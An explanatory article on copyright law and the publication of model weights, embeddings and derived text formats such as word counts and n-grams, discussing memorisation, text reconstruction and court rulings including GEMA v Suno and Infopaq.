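# Copyright and the publication of model weights, embeddings and other data derived from protected texts

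## What gets published, and which rights it touches

Copyright gives authors control over the copying and publication of their wording, but not over facts and ideas. Computers can turn protected texts into tables of word counts, embeddings (long lists of numbers) and language models. Whether the people who make these may publish them without permission from the rightholder (the author, or whoever now holds the author's rights) depends on how much of the original wording they contain, how easily someone could extract it, and which country's law applies.

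Literary scholars met the problem early. Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021), in *InvBERT*, describe a narrow window of usable literature, roughly 1800 to 1920, because older books are hard to digitise and newer ones are largely in copyright. A scholar of postwar fiction can often analyse novels that she cannot share, so nobody else can rerun her analysis. Developers of language models face the same issue on a much larger scale when they publish a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its output) for anyone to download and run, which is called an open-weight release. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and think the legality of many language models may depend on whether the weights are copies of the training texts.

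### One sentence in four forms

Suppose a novel still in copyright contains the sentence "The harbour master wound the clock, and the clock forgot the harbour." Someone who has processed the novel could publish four quite different things.

The most cautious option is to publish a derived text format, which is data computed from a text, such as word counts, that allow analysis without disclosing the text. *Derived Text Formats*, a page from Germany's national research data infrastructure (NFDI), describes four basic operations that produce these formats and can apply to anything from a single word to a whole corpus. Genêt and Weimer's poster *Löschen, Behalten, Ersetzen und Vertauschen* lists four in its title: deleting, keeping, replacing and swapping. Replacing each word with its part of speech turns the sentence into article, noun, noun, verb, article, noun and so on, which keeps the order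 of the parts of speech but none of the wording.

Deleting the word order leaves a count: "the" four times, "clock" and "harbour" twice each, and "and", "forgot", "master" and "wound" once each. Those twelve words can be arranged in 4,989,600 orders. If the scholar counts neighbouring pairs instead ("the harbour" twice, "harbour master" once, and so on), only six orders remain possible. One of the five wrong ones is passable English: "The clock forgot the clock, and the harbour master wound the harbour." In practice the counts usually cover longer stretches of text. *User Story 601*, from Text+, a German consortium for language data, proposes annotating each word with its dictionary form and part of speech, then cutting the text into segments of a fixed length.

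Embeddings carry far more information. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token (a word or piece of a word), a sentence or a passage. Older methods such as Word2Vec give every word one fixed list, so both occurrences of "clock" would get identical numbers. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes each token's list from the whole sentence, so the two occurrences get different numbers because one clock is wound and the other forgets. In BERT's standard version, the published file would hold about a dozen lists of 768 numbers each. A person couldn't read the sentence from these numbers, but the lists keep the order of the tokens, and the wording can be recovered to the extent that someone can reverse the computation. Kugler and colleagues tried this. In favourable conditions, with access to BERT's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), they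 recovered about 97% of sentences without an error.

The encoder is the model that turns text into embeddings. If the scholar used BERT as Google published it, and the novel was not among its training texts, the encoder contains nothing from the novel. If she trained it further on her own corpus, the sentence about the harbour master may have left a trace in the weights. BERT is trained by hiding words and adjusting the weights until the model predicts them better, so the encoder might now give "clock" a slightly higher probability as the thing a harbour master winds.

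An encoder matters mainly for what it lets people do with embeddings published alongside it. Kugler and colleagues call a release white-box when anyone can inspect and alter the encoder and tokeniser, and black-box when outsiders can only submit text and get embeddings back. Even with black-box access, an outsider can embed her own texts and train a second model on the pairs of texts and embeddings to turn embeddings back into words.

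Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) describes how a generative model's weights are produced. The German music collecting society GEMA had sued Suno, a US company whose model generates songs, over six compositions. Suno split its training material into tokens and turned the tokens into lists of numbers. It used these to adjust a separate set of parameters, the weights, which were random at the start, over many cycles of calculation. The finished model consists of the adjusted parameters and contains no audio files. Developers train text models in much the same way.

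The weights therefore let the model compute a probability for every possible next token after "and the clock", but the words of the invented sentence are not written down anywhere in them. In ordinary English, "struck" or "stopped" is much more likely than "forgot". If the novel appeared once in the training data, "forgot" may have become only slightly more likely. If thousands of web pages quote the line, its probability may be close to 1. If the model gives each of the last three words a probability of 0.9, it will finish the sentence correctly about 73 times in 100. At 0.05 per word, it will do so about once in 8,000 attempts. Lemley and Cooper use the term memorisation when the learned relationships are strong enough that the model could, in many circumstances, generate the work.

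### One text or many

Embeddings of a novel represent only that novel. Every number in the file comes from a known passage, so whoever publishes the file knows whose permission might be needed.

Models are different because training blends the influence of many texts in the same numbers. A model may contain nearly all of one book and nothing recognisable of another, so its size relative to its training data is weak evidence of whether it contains a particular work. Suno argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data, according to an analysis by Conventus Law. The court was not persuaded, because GEMA claimed only that the model stored the six songs at issue. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz writes in TechnoLlama's *GEMA v Suno* that nobody can know in advance whether a model has memorised a given work. Someone who publishes weights may therefore be publishing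 protected text without knowing which text it is or whose it is.

### What the law protects

Protected expression is the original wording of a work, not its facts, ideas or style. If a story describes a harbour master winding a clock, anyone may report that he wound it, but the twist at the end, where the clock forgets the harbour, belongs to the author.

The threshold for copyright protection is low. United States law protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression", and Munich Regional Court I, reading the American precedents, found that a very small amount of creativity is enough. In Europe the leading case is *Infopaq*. The Court of Justice of the European Union held there that copying as few as eleven words can be a reproduction if they reflect the author's originality (Philipp Hacker, *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU*,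 Verfassungsblog, 2025). The clock sentence has twelve words, but copyright does not cover the fact that "clock" occurs twice in it. Courts disagree about where embeddings and weights fall between protected text and facts about that text.

Press publishers have a related right to control how internet services use their publications online. This right is at stake in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice. The Hungarian publisher does not claim copyright in its articles, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the court on the case, nonetheless draws the same distinction as in copyright between the form in which an article presents the news, which the right covers, and the news itself, which remains free.

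### The exclusive rights

Four exclusive rights matter to someone who publishes data made from a text.

The reproduction right is the right to make copies. Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, known as the InfoSoc Directive, covers copying "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part" (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). It also covers temporary copies. US law defines copies as material objects from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine. The Munich court read the reproduction right as covering copies that humans cannot understand, so a file of numbers can still be a copy.

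Distribution is the right to pass copies to the public, by sale or otherwise. In EU law it concerns physical objects, such as a hard disk containing a corpus. American courts apply it to downloads as well.

For most releases in Europe, the more important right is the right to make a work available to the public, under Article 3 of the InfoSoc Directive. It covers giving people access to a work "from a place and at a time individually chosen by them". Uploading a file to an open repository closely fits that description if the file contains the work.

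The right of making available applies less clearly to a model that users reach only through a website. In the Suno case, GEMA's claim under this right failed on the evidence, because it had taken up to 176 identical prompts to get a matching song, and users could hardly call up the work when they pleased. The court still found against Suno under the broader right of communication to the public. According to Conventus Law's summary, the court held that a provider infringes as soon as it opens access to a model that holds memorised works ready for retrieval, whether or not anyone retrieves them. United States law has no separate right called making available, and rightholders there rely mainly on the rights of distribution, public performance and public display.

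Adaptation covers translations, film versions and other reworkings. American law calls these derivative works and gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to prepare them. The EU has harmonised the adaptation right only for computer programs and databases and otherwise leaves it to the member states. A table of word counts may be derived from a novel in the computational sense, but it is legally a derivative work only if it contains some of the novel's protected expression.

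### Exceptions, and the order of the questions

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains exceptions that allow some copying for text and data mining (TDM). It defines TDM as any automated technique for analysing digital texts or data to generate information, for example about patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, meaning that they are entitled to read them. Article 4 extends the permission to anyone, including companies, unless the rightholder has opted out. Neither article mentions offering the results of the analysis to the public.

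The Court of Justice of the European Union has yet to settle whether training a generative model counts as mining. Advocate General Szpunar advised on 3 November 2026 that, as a rule, it does. According to the Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical in this case, since nothing shows that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles, and his opinion does not bind the judges. They had not ruled by late November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

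The United States has no comparable mining exception. Defendants there rely on fair use, an open-ended defence. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market.

Hacker divides the copyright problems of generative AI into training, the model itself and the model's output. Someone deciding on a release needs a somewhat finer sequence, and it starts with the artefact. Does it contain protected expression? If it does not, publishing it infringes none of the four rights, and the analysis of the release can stop there. (The copies made along the way are a separate matter. A harmless table of word counts does not excuse the downloading of pirated novels to compute it.)

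If the artefact contains protected expression, the next question is whether the law reserves the planned release to the rightholder. Keeping embeddings on a university server involves reproduction, and posting them on the open web adds a second act, making available. If an act is reserved, the next step is to check whether an exception covers that specific act. Permission to copy novels for analysis does not automatically extend to publishing a file from which others can recover the novels.

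The remaining issue is the text a model produces after its release, when other people prompt it. If it reproduces a chapter of a protected book, responsibility could fall on the developer, a company that runs the model as a service, or the user who typed the prompt. In the Suno case, the company blamed the users, but the Munich court held the company responsible.

### Which country's law

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the acts that take place there. Suno had trained its model in the United States, but the model that served German users was on servers in Germany. Munich Regional Court I made separate orders for the two acts. It applied German law, against the background of the EU directives, to the model in Germany and held that the memorised songs were reproductions. It applied American law to the training under Article 8(1) of the Rome II Regulation, the EU's rules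 on which law governs claims outside contract. Under that article, the applicable law is that of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, which can be outside the EU.

A German court considered the four fair use factors and found that none favoured Suno. It left open whether the weights are copies under American law.

This part of the ruling may not last. The court took jurisdiction over the American training through a special rule for collecting societies, which an individual novelist could not use. In a TechnoLlama post of August 2026, Guadamuz accepts much of the reasoning on memorisation but doubts that an American court would enforce the order. The judgment closes only the first instance, and Suno could still appeal when Conventus Law published its analysis.

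It is much less controversial that a single project can fall under several countries' laws, and open releases add to their number. A laboratory in Lyon might train a model on rented machines in Virginia and upload the weights to a repository hosted in Ireland, from which a student in Seoul downloads them. American law governs the copying during training. If the weights contain protected text, Irish law governs the copy on the server and Korean law governs the new copy on the student's laptop. A successful fair use defence in Virginia would not make either copy lawful.

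## When encoded data count as a copy

A file of numbers infringes the reproduction right only if the law treats it as a copy of a text, or of a protected part of one. Legislators wrote the main American, British and European rules between 1976 and 2001, and none mentions embeddings or weights, so courts have to work from general wording and from older disputes over subjects such as piano rolls and video games.

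### The statutory tests

Under section 101 of the US Copyright Act, a copy is a physical object that holds a work. The recording method can be one "now known or later developed", and people must be able to perceive or reproduce the work from the object, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Strictly speaking, the copy is therefore the disk rather than the file on it. The work must also be fixed stably enough to last for more than a transitory period.

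Lemley and Cooper point out that the American definitions contradict each other. A work counts as fixed only if its embodiment is "by or under the authority of the author", so, read literally, a pirated copy would not be a copy. Courts have ignored the problem. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the plain wording cannot settle whether weights are copies, and that judges may need to consider policy, logic and the purpose of the law.

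Article 2 of the EU's InfoSoc Directive gives authors control over the act of "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction" in any form, but the directive does not define a copy.

Under section 17 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying a literary work means "reproducing the work in any material form", which includes storing it electronically. Under section 27, an article is an infringing copy "if its making constituted an infringement of the copyright in the work in question". An imported article also qualifies if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed. Getty Images relied on that rule in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, where the High Court in London held in November 2025 that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy.

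The American definition depends on what someone could get out of an object, and section 27 on how someone made it. They give the same answer for a printed book but can give different answers for encoded data.

### Encodings that nobody can read

For a time, American law required a copy to be readable. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this requirement in *White-Smith Music Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908), in which a music publisher sued a company that sold player pianos and their perforated paper rolls. An arranger used the printed score to mark the position and size of each hole in a roll, and the piano turned the holes back into the tune. The publisher argued that copyright protected the order of the notes in any form. The Court disagreed, defining a copy of a composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation" and treating a roll as part of a machine. Justice Holmes concurred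 because of earlier rulings, but he thought that in principle anything that mechanically reproduces the sounds should count as a copy.

Weights would fall outside the Court's definition because nobody can read a novel in them. But Congress reversed the outcome a year later with the Copyright Act of 1909, which gave composers control over mechanical reproductions of their music, subject to a compulsory licence at two cents a copy. The 1976 Act then changed the definition itself by adding the words about a machine or device. Since that Act took effect in 1978, the fact that people can't read an encoding has not been a defence in the United States.

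Compressed files clearly count as copies under the modern wording. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who transfers the film *Barbie* from a Blu-ray disc to a drive, at a lower resolution and in a different file format. The drive is still a copy, because software can play the film from it. The same is true of files in "lossy" formats such as JPEG, which discard some detail to save space. Lemley and Cooper call such a file an imperfect or partial copy.

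Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) extend the comparison to weights in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*. They argue that training compresses the data, so the weights are a reproduction of the training texts or, more likely, a derivative work. This goes too far if it means that a model contains everything it learned from. A JPEG file preserves the whole picture in slightly degraded form, but a model memorises some works and not others, so the comparison holds only for the passages it has memorised.

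In *Micro Star v. FormGen Inc* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that Micro Star had probably infringed copyright in the computer game Duke Nukem 3D by selling files that contained none of the game's protected pictures. The game had an engine, a library of art, and MAP files that listed which image went where in each level. The court compared the MAP files to a paint-by-numbers kit without the paint. Players could build their own levels, and Micro Star downloaded 300 of these and sold them on a CD. It argued unsuccessfully that the MAP files copied nothing because every image came from the library on the customer's own computer.

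The court gave two main reasons. First, the MAP files described what appeared on the screen in exact detail, much as sheet music describes a melody, and that was permanent enough. Second, the work Micro Star had taken was the Duke Nukem story, and the new levels were sequels to it. The court contrasted an earlier case about the Game Genie, a device that let players change single values in Nintendo games, such as a character's strength, because those values did not describe the display.

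A file can infringe without containing any recognisable piece of a protected work, if it specifies a protected result precisely and people already have the component that supplies the rest. The ruling is limited evidence about weights, because the court was deciding on a preliminary injunction and found a derivative work, not a word-for-word copy. Lemley and Cooper add that a game's content is largely predetermined, whereas a model can respond to the same prompt with a protected passage once and something harmless the next time.

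### How much of a work is enough

In *Infopaq*, a Danish media-monitoring company scanned newspaper articles, searched them for keywords, and printed each keyword with the five words on either side, producing eleven-word extracts. The Court of Justice held in 2009 that copyright does not protect single words, but that an author's choice, sequence and combination of words can be original. It left the Danish courts to decide whether a particular extract expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The ruling did not make eleven words a threshold for protection, and a longer extract is still unprotected if it lacks originality.

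The Court also noted that Infopaq's process could capture many extracts from one article, which together might reconstitute longer passages that do show the author's originality. The same concern could apply to anyone who publishes a large collection of small fragments.

In *Pelham* (2019), a hip-hop producer had looped about two seconds of rhythm from a Kraftwerk recording. The Court of Justice held that even a very short sample reproduces part of the recording, unless the user has altered it so much that the ear no longer recognises it. The case concerned the related right of record producers, which requires no originality, so a copyright claim over a text must still satisfy *Infopaq*. But the ruling suggests that changes can take a fragment outside the reproduction right. For encoded data, the comparison should be made after decoding, since even the bytes of an MP3 file are not recognisable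 as a song until they are decoded.

Under British law, copying infringes only if it takes a substantial part of the work, which judges assess by quality more than length. American courts require copying of more than a trivial amount of protected expression. Cooper and Grimmelmann give two examples of how little length matters. One court held that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug were enough to infringe the copyright in the film, while another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" was not copyrightable.

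Researchers often count a passage as memorised if a model reproduces fifty tokens of it word for word, which is roughly a sentence of English. This threshold is convenient for measurement, but it isn't a legal test in the United States or Europe. A model could meet it by reproducing part of a standard copyright notice, which has no value to the author, while a chapter copied with a few words changed would infringe even if no fifty tokens in a row matched.

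### Whether memorised text is in the model

Cooper and Grimmelmann start from the legal definition of a copy, which covers anything from which someone can reconstruct enough of the work, however the data are encoded. They say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. If both definitions are right, the model is a copy of what it has memorised, and it became one during training, before anyone prompted it.

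Cooper and Grimmelmann's evidence that model weights contain training data comes from what models produce. When researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a grainy but near-identical version of one photograph from its training set. Countless other pictures would have suited the prompt, so chance cannot explain the match. The prompt did not contain the photograph, so the information must have come from the weights. Nobody can identify which weights are responsible, but Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that physicists infer the existence of black holes from their effects without observing them directly.

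The claim has limits. A generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford may raise copyright problems, but it is not evidence of memorisation, because no such photograph was in the training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann also leave open whether a model that is a copy infringes. They would rather courts excused some models as fair use than denied that those models are copies.

Guadamuz takes the opposite view in TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization*, where he writes that "memorization is not an exclusive right of the author, reproduction is". He wants lawyers to leave memorisation out of their arguments because it is rare, and because showing that it happens in general proves nothing about a particular work. He thinks the proof lies in the output. But he accepts that a rightholder has a case if she can prove that a model is capable of reproducing her work. That is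 close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's own test, and much of their disagreement with him is about evidence.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, Munich Regional Court I held that a language model's weights reproduced song lyrics. Wyczik (2025) disputes this in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, arguing that weights store statistical relationships and that a copy exists only when someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Otherwise, he fears, lawyers will return to debating whether a link is a copy of the page it leads to.

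Calling encoded data "statistical" does not by itself show that they aren't a copy. A table of how often each twelve-word sequence occurs in a novel is statistical, yet a patient reader could reconstruct the novel from it. The "normal use" test does not clearly help the developers of language models either. A base model is meant to continue text, so if a user enters the first lines of a novel and the model produces the rest, the user has perceived it through normal use. Wyczik concedes that his test does not fully solve the problem.

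Like Suno, he also argues that a model is too small to hold its training data. Researchers have estimated that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, which comes to 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. Wyczik infers that models cannot store entire works verbatim. The inference fails on his own numbers: a novel in plain text takes up about half a megabyte, so 450 megabytes would hold some 900 novels. (Lemley and Cooper warn against using the estimate generally in any case, since it comes from small models under special experimental conditions.)

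A submission on the website of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, defines memorisation as a measure of whether a model can generate output similar to its training data. It concludes that memorisation is not an act of reproduction. But section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a copy, roughly, as an object from which a machine can generate the work.

These arguments weaken the statistical view as a general rule, but it is still persuasive in marginal cases. How marginal a case is depends on what the user contributes, how hard she has to try to recover the text, and whether the mere possibility of recovery is enough to make the data a copy.

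### How much of the text the prompt supplies

When the New York Times showed that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles, the economist Tyler Cowen joked that by the same logic it should sue the toothpick company. If you measure a toothpick precisely enough, in the right units, you can convert its length into binary and then into English and get the text of today's newspaper.

The joke works because the measuring instructions would have to contain the whole newspaper. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare it to a "model" that repeats its prompt, which can output any article it is given without containing any of them. Chatbots can also repeat their prompts. ChatGPT repeated the opening lines of *Star Trek* when asked, but it repeated a parody about spices that Cooper and Grimmelmann had made up just as well, so neither result is evidence of memorisation.

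Lemley and Cooper make the same point about Microsoft Word, which contains every letter needed for *Hamlet* but displays the play only if a user types it in.

Extraction is different because the model outputs text that was not in the prompt. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini describes running GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with no meaningful input and getting passages that appear word for word in its training data. In another experiment, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever. After a while it stopped and produced a near-exact copy of a biography of the novelist Holly Black.

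Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, are not convinced that extraction shows a copy in the weights. According to Lemley and Cooper, the paper compares extraction to brain-scan research, where a scan carries some information about what a person saw, but a separate program must infer a recognisable picture from it. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no separate program, because the model under study generates the passage itself.

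At least for long passages, the stronger argument is that the text a model reproduces comes from its weights rather than from the prompt. A fair test is to exclude any text the prompt supplied and examine the rest of the output. If a user types one sentence and gets a chapter, the chapter came from the weights. But if she types most of a stanza and gets only the last two words, the model may have predicted them from ordinary English usage or an obvious rhyme.

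### How much effort recovery takes

In The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), Lemley was unsure whether a model contains a book or only a set of instructions for making one on request. The article he published with Cooper in July 2026 tentatively answers that it depends on how much effort it takes to extract the book. If a short prompt reliably produces the book, as it does for the first *Harry Potter* novel with Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, they expect an American court to find a copy in the model. If the book emerges only after many attempts with varying results, they think the model contains ingredients for the text but not a copy of it.

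One argument starts from the fact that a model generates text token by token, with many possible continuations along the way. Suppose it reproduces a protected passage once in 1,000 attempts. It would be odd to say that the weights already contained the other 999 outputs, since a model can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. It then seems inconsistent to say that the weights already contained the infringing output.

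Lemley and Cooper also give the counterargument. The protected passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each alternative has a probability of one in 100 million, which makes the passage 100,000 times as probable as any alternative. Software that searches for the most probable sequence, instead of drawing tokens at random, may find it on the first attempt. The number of attempts needed therefore depends partly on the software, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose which software to use.

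A comparison with unseen text gives a steadier measure. For passages from sequels published after a model's training, Lemley and Cooper report probabilities between 10<sup>-27</sup> and 10<sup>-16</sup>. Even at the upper end, producing such a passage would take about ten trillion times as many attempts as producing one with odds of one in 1,000. In terms of information, picking one output from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, while picking out a passage with a probability of 10<sup>-16</sup> takes about 53. Most of the information that distinguishes the one-in-1,000 passage from other plausible English therefore still comes from the weights, so "ingredients" is a doubtful description of it.

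The effort needed to recover a work may matter less in Europe, because Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive doesn't mention it. The Munich court found reproductions in Suno's weights even though GEMA needed many attempts to get a matching song.

### Whether anyone must have recovered the text

The American definition of a copy covers objects from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, so a book in a locked warehouse is a copy even if nobody ever opens it. American courts have generally rejected the idea that a copy counts only once it communicates something to a person. Lemley and Cooper conclude that if a model contains a copy, creating or downloading the model is prima facie infringement (infringement unless a defence applies), even if the model never outputs the text.

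One American appeals court has suggested that merely storing material that no one can access might not infringe copyright, and Lemley and Cooper think judges might dismiss a practically inaccessible copy as trivial. They admit that such a ruling would extend existing doctrine. It would also help the operator of a filtered chatbot more than the publisher of open weights, who cannot make downloaders keep the filters on.

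Whether a model contains a copy is separate from whether a claimant can prove it, and Guadamuz's insistence on output makes sense as a requirement for proof. A claimant who cannot extract any of her novel from a model will struggle to show that it is there. Lemley and Cooper tried to extract Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which they know was in Llama's training data. The model named some of the characters but did not reproduce the book. Judging by current extraction methods, they see no copy in the model in any meaningful legal sense.

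A failed attempt to extract text from a model is weak evidence that later attempts will fail. Better methods have repeatedly found memorised text that older ones missed, and a publisher cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Section 101 covers works fixed by any method "now known or later developed". It is less clear from the text whether a recovery method invented after release can count as the "aid" of a machine.

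### Two files that mean nothing alone

Recovery can also depend on a second file. With the letters of the alphabet numbered from 0 for A to 25 for Z, the word "clock" becomes 2, 11, 14, 2, 10. Adding a random key of 17, 4, 22, 9, 1, and starting again from 0 whenever a sum passes 25, gives 19, 15, 10, 11, 11, or TPKLL. Anyone with both TPKLL and the key can subtract the key to get "clock".

From TPKLL alone, she learns only that the word has five letters. The key 2, 7, 15, 7, 20 would turn the same letters into "river", and every other five-letter word also has a key that produces it. The original key alone is a list of random numbers. Cryptographers call this method a one-time pad. It works just as well for a novel if the key is random, as long as the novel, and used only once.

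If someone publishes the encrypted novel in one place and the key in another, neither file is a copy under a test that looks at each one separately. The encrypted file isn't necessarily the one computed from the novel. To encrypt the word "clock" as TPKLL, the person could have picked TPKLL at random and then computed the key from it and "clock". The two files would look the same either way. A rule about how someone made an article, like section 27 of the British Act, might tell them apart, but only by attaching liability to whichever file the person computed second.

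Ordinary encryption is easier to judge than the one-time pad. A 32-byte key can decrypt an entire novel but is far too short to contain one, so the text must be in the encrypted file. A one-time pad splits the information between two files, so the text can be recovered only by combining them.

If one person posts both halves, judging them separately would be absurd, because she could then publish any book without liability by splitting it into two scrambled files. But courts cannot treat a file as a copy merely because some other file would turn it into the novel. Anyone can compute such a partner for any sufficiently long file, including a folder of holiday photographs. As in Cowen's toothpick example, all the information about the novel would then come from the partner.

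A workable rule has to look at how the files came to fit together and who knew about it. The Ninth Circuit did something similar in *Micro Star* when it considered the MAP files together with an art library that Micro Star never sold. It noted that the files worked only with Duke Nukem 3D, and that they would not have incorporated the game's protected expression if another game could have used them to tell the story of "a mousy fellow" in a beige maze. The Court of Justice also looked beyond single fragments in *Infopaq* and *Mircom* (2021). In *Mircom*, it held that people who upload pieces of a film file over a peer-to-peer network can be making the film available, even though a piece may be useless by itself. None of these rulings deals with two strangers who independently publish files that complete each other.

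Research data can raise this problem in a milder form. For the invented sentence about the harbour master, the word counts alone leave millions of possible word orders, but adding the sequence of parts of speech reduces them to 60. A scholar who publishes the parts of speech after a colleague has posted the word counts therefore makes much more of the text recoverable than her file would alone, and she can check this before she uploads it.

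The encoder that produced a novel's embeddings is often already public. If the encoder was not trained on the novel, the embeddings and the encoder together resemble an encrypted text and a key that anyone can download. It should make little difference that the scholar who published the embeddings did not post the encoder herself.

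## Word counts, n-grams and other derived text formats

Anyone who makes a derived text format has to remove enough of the text that readers can't reconstruct it, but leave enough for other researchers to study. In *Abgeleitete Textformate* ("Derived Text Formats"), Schöch, Döhl and colleagues (2020) worked through the main options using Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest*. They distinguish a word's spelling, dictionary form, part of speech, meaning, grammatical role, position and frequency. Each format keeps some of these and drops or simplifies others.

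### Counting words

The simplest format lists how often each word occurs in the whole text. In *Effi Briest*, "und" (and) occurs 4,087 times and "ich" (I) 1,715 times. Although the list doesn't preserve word order, it is enough for some methods of identifying an author, which compare how often writers use common words. It can't show how a novel's topics change from chapter to chapter. Schöch and colleagues consider the format clearly lawful to publish, because nobody could recognise the novel by looking at the list, let alone rebuild it.

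Counting words page by page preserves more of a book's structure. HathiTrust, a digital library run by American universities, holds millions of scanned books, and its research centre publishes page-level counts for them. HathiTrust Research Center's *Extracted Features [v.2.0]* covers 17.1 million volumes, 6.2 billion pages and 2.9 trillion tokens as of February 2020, and takes up four terabytes when compressed. About 10.6 million of the volumes, or 62%, are in copyright. For each page, it gives the words with their parts of speech and frequencies, the number of lines, and counts of the characters that begin and end lines. Version 2.5 has since replaced it.

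An in-copyright page in version 2.0 has about 457 tokens on average, far too many to guess their order from the counts. But a page with only a haiku on it may have a dozen words, and the data on line beginnings and endings narrow the possible orders further. Grisse's legal analysis of these formats, *Nutzbarmachung urheberrechtlich geschützter Textbestände für die Forschung durch Dritte* (2020), makes an exception for very short texts because grammar alone may determine how the words fit together.

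The centre also publishes a richer dataset on about 213,000 volumes of English-language fiction. The HathiTrust Research Center's *HTRC Derived Datasets* explains that it lists each character's names and possessions, the words that describe the character, and what the character does and undergoes. The centre releases only files that nobody could easily turn back into the book. That protects the wording, but copyright in a novel can also cover its plot and its characters' relationships. A list of what a character does comes closer to reproducing these elements than a word count does, even without the order of events.

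### Chaining n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. A table of n-grams lists each sequence with its frequency, so it preserves word order over short distances. Because neighbouring n-grams overlap, a reader can often rejoin them.

Take the earlier sentence "The harbour master wound the clock, and the clock forgot the harbour." Without capitals and punctuation, it produces ten three-word sequences, which a publisher might list alphabetically:

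- and the clock
- clock and the
- clock forgot the
- forgot the harbour
- harbour master wound
- master wound the
- the clock and
- the clock forgot
- the harbour master
- wound the clock

Suppose a reader knows that the sentence starts with "the harbour". The only entry that fits is "the harbour master". Its last two words lead to "harbour master wound", then to "master wound the" and "wound the clock". Now there are two options, "the clock and" and "the clock forgot". If she picks "forgot", she continues to "forgot the harbour" and gets stuck with three entries left over. So "and" has to come first, and the whole sentence follows. (Without the hint about the opening, ten chains would fit, because the sentence ends with the two words it began with and the chain closes into a ring.)

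Counts of longer sequences leave far fewer possible word orders. With the same hint, counts of single words leave 302,400 possible orders, counts of word pairs leave two, and counts of triples leave one.

A novel has many more forks, since phrases such as "in the middle of" recur with different continuations. Gallé and Tealdi (2015), in *Reconstructing Textual Documents from n-grams*, asked which passages someone could still recover with certainty. They represented the table of n-gram counts as a network in which each n-gram is a link, so that every possible reconstruction is a route that uses each link as many times as its n-gram was counted. The number of routes grows extremely fast, and in general nobody can tell which is the original. But some stretches of text occur in every route, so they must be in the original, and two rules for merging links find all of them.

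They tested the method on books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright texts. Gallé reports in a summary of the work that the blocks recovered from five-word sequences averaged 55 words (about five lines), and the longest had 650 (about a page). Both figures are well above the eleven words at issue in *Infopaq*. This supports the view of Schöch and colleagues that even tables of two- to five-word sequences are risky when they cover a single book.

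One common remedy is a frequency cut-off, which deletes any n-gram that occurs fewer than a set number of times. In the harbour sentence, a cut-off of two would delete every triple and leave only two pairs, "the clock" and "the harbour". But Gallé and Tealdi found that removing rare n-grams did little to prevent reconstruction in their tests. Adding a small number of invented n-grams, chosen to create false connections, made the text much harder to reconstruct and left the table almost as useful for building a language model. The table might be less useful to a scholar looking up a rare phrase, because she couldn't tell whether the phrase was real.

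The Google Books n-gram dataset applies a cut-off to a very large collection. The first version, from 2010, drew on about 5.2 million books and 500 billion words, and the 2012 version used more than eight million books. Google publishes yearly counts for sequences of up to five words and omits any that occur fewer than 40 times in the collection. Most distinctive phrases in a novel occur less often than that, and the counts don't show which book a phrase came from. The poor results for cut-offs in the Gutenberg experiment therefore probably don't apply to Google's dataset.

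In a small example, Schöch and colleagues counted three-word sequences across five of Fontane's stories and dropped those that occurred fewer than five times. The most frequent sequences left were "gott sei dank" (thank God), with 43 occurrences, and "ja gnädigste frau" (yes, dear madam), with 17. These are ordinary phrases of the period that nobody owns. But a line quoted in dozens of later books could also survive such a cut-off, and so could a whole novel if the collection contained enough editions of it. Schöch and colleagues accept that some longer chains remain possible and suggest that libraries would need a probabilistic measure to decide when a collection is too small.

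### Shuffling and masking

Another method is to cut a text into segments and shuffle the words within each segment, but keep the segments in order. This suits topic modelling, which looks for groups of words that tend to occur together.

Segment length matters most here. Shuffling the harbour sentence as one segment leaves millions of possible orders, the same number as a word count leaves. Shuffling it in segments of three words leaves only 1,296, and a reader can solve each segment separately, for example by putting "master", "the" and "harbour" in order without a computer. Ten different words have about 3.6 million orders, and fifty have about 3 × 10<sup>64</sup>.

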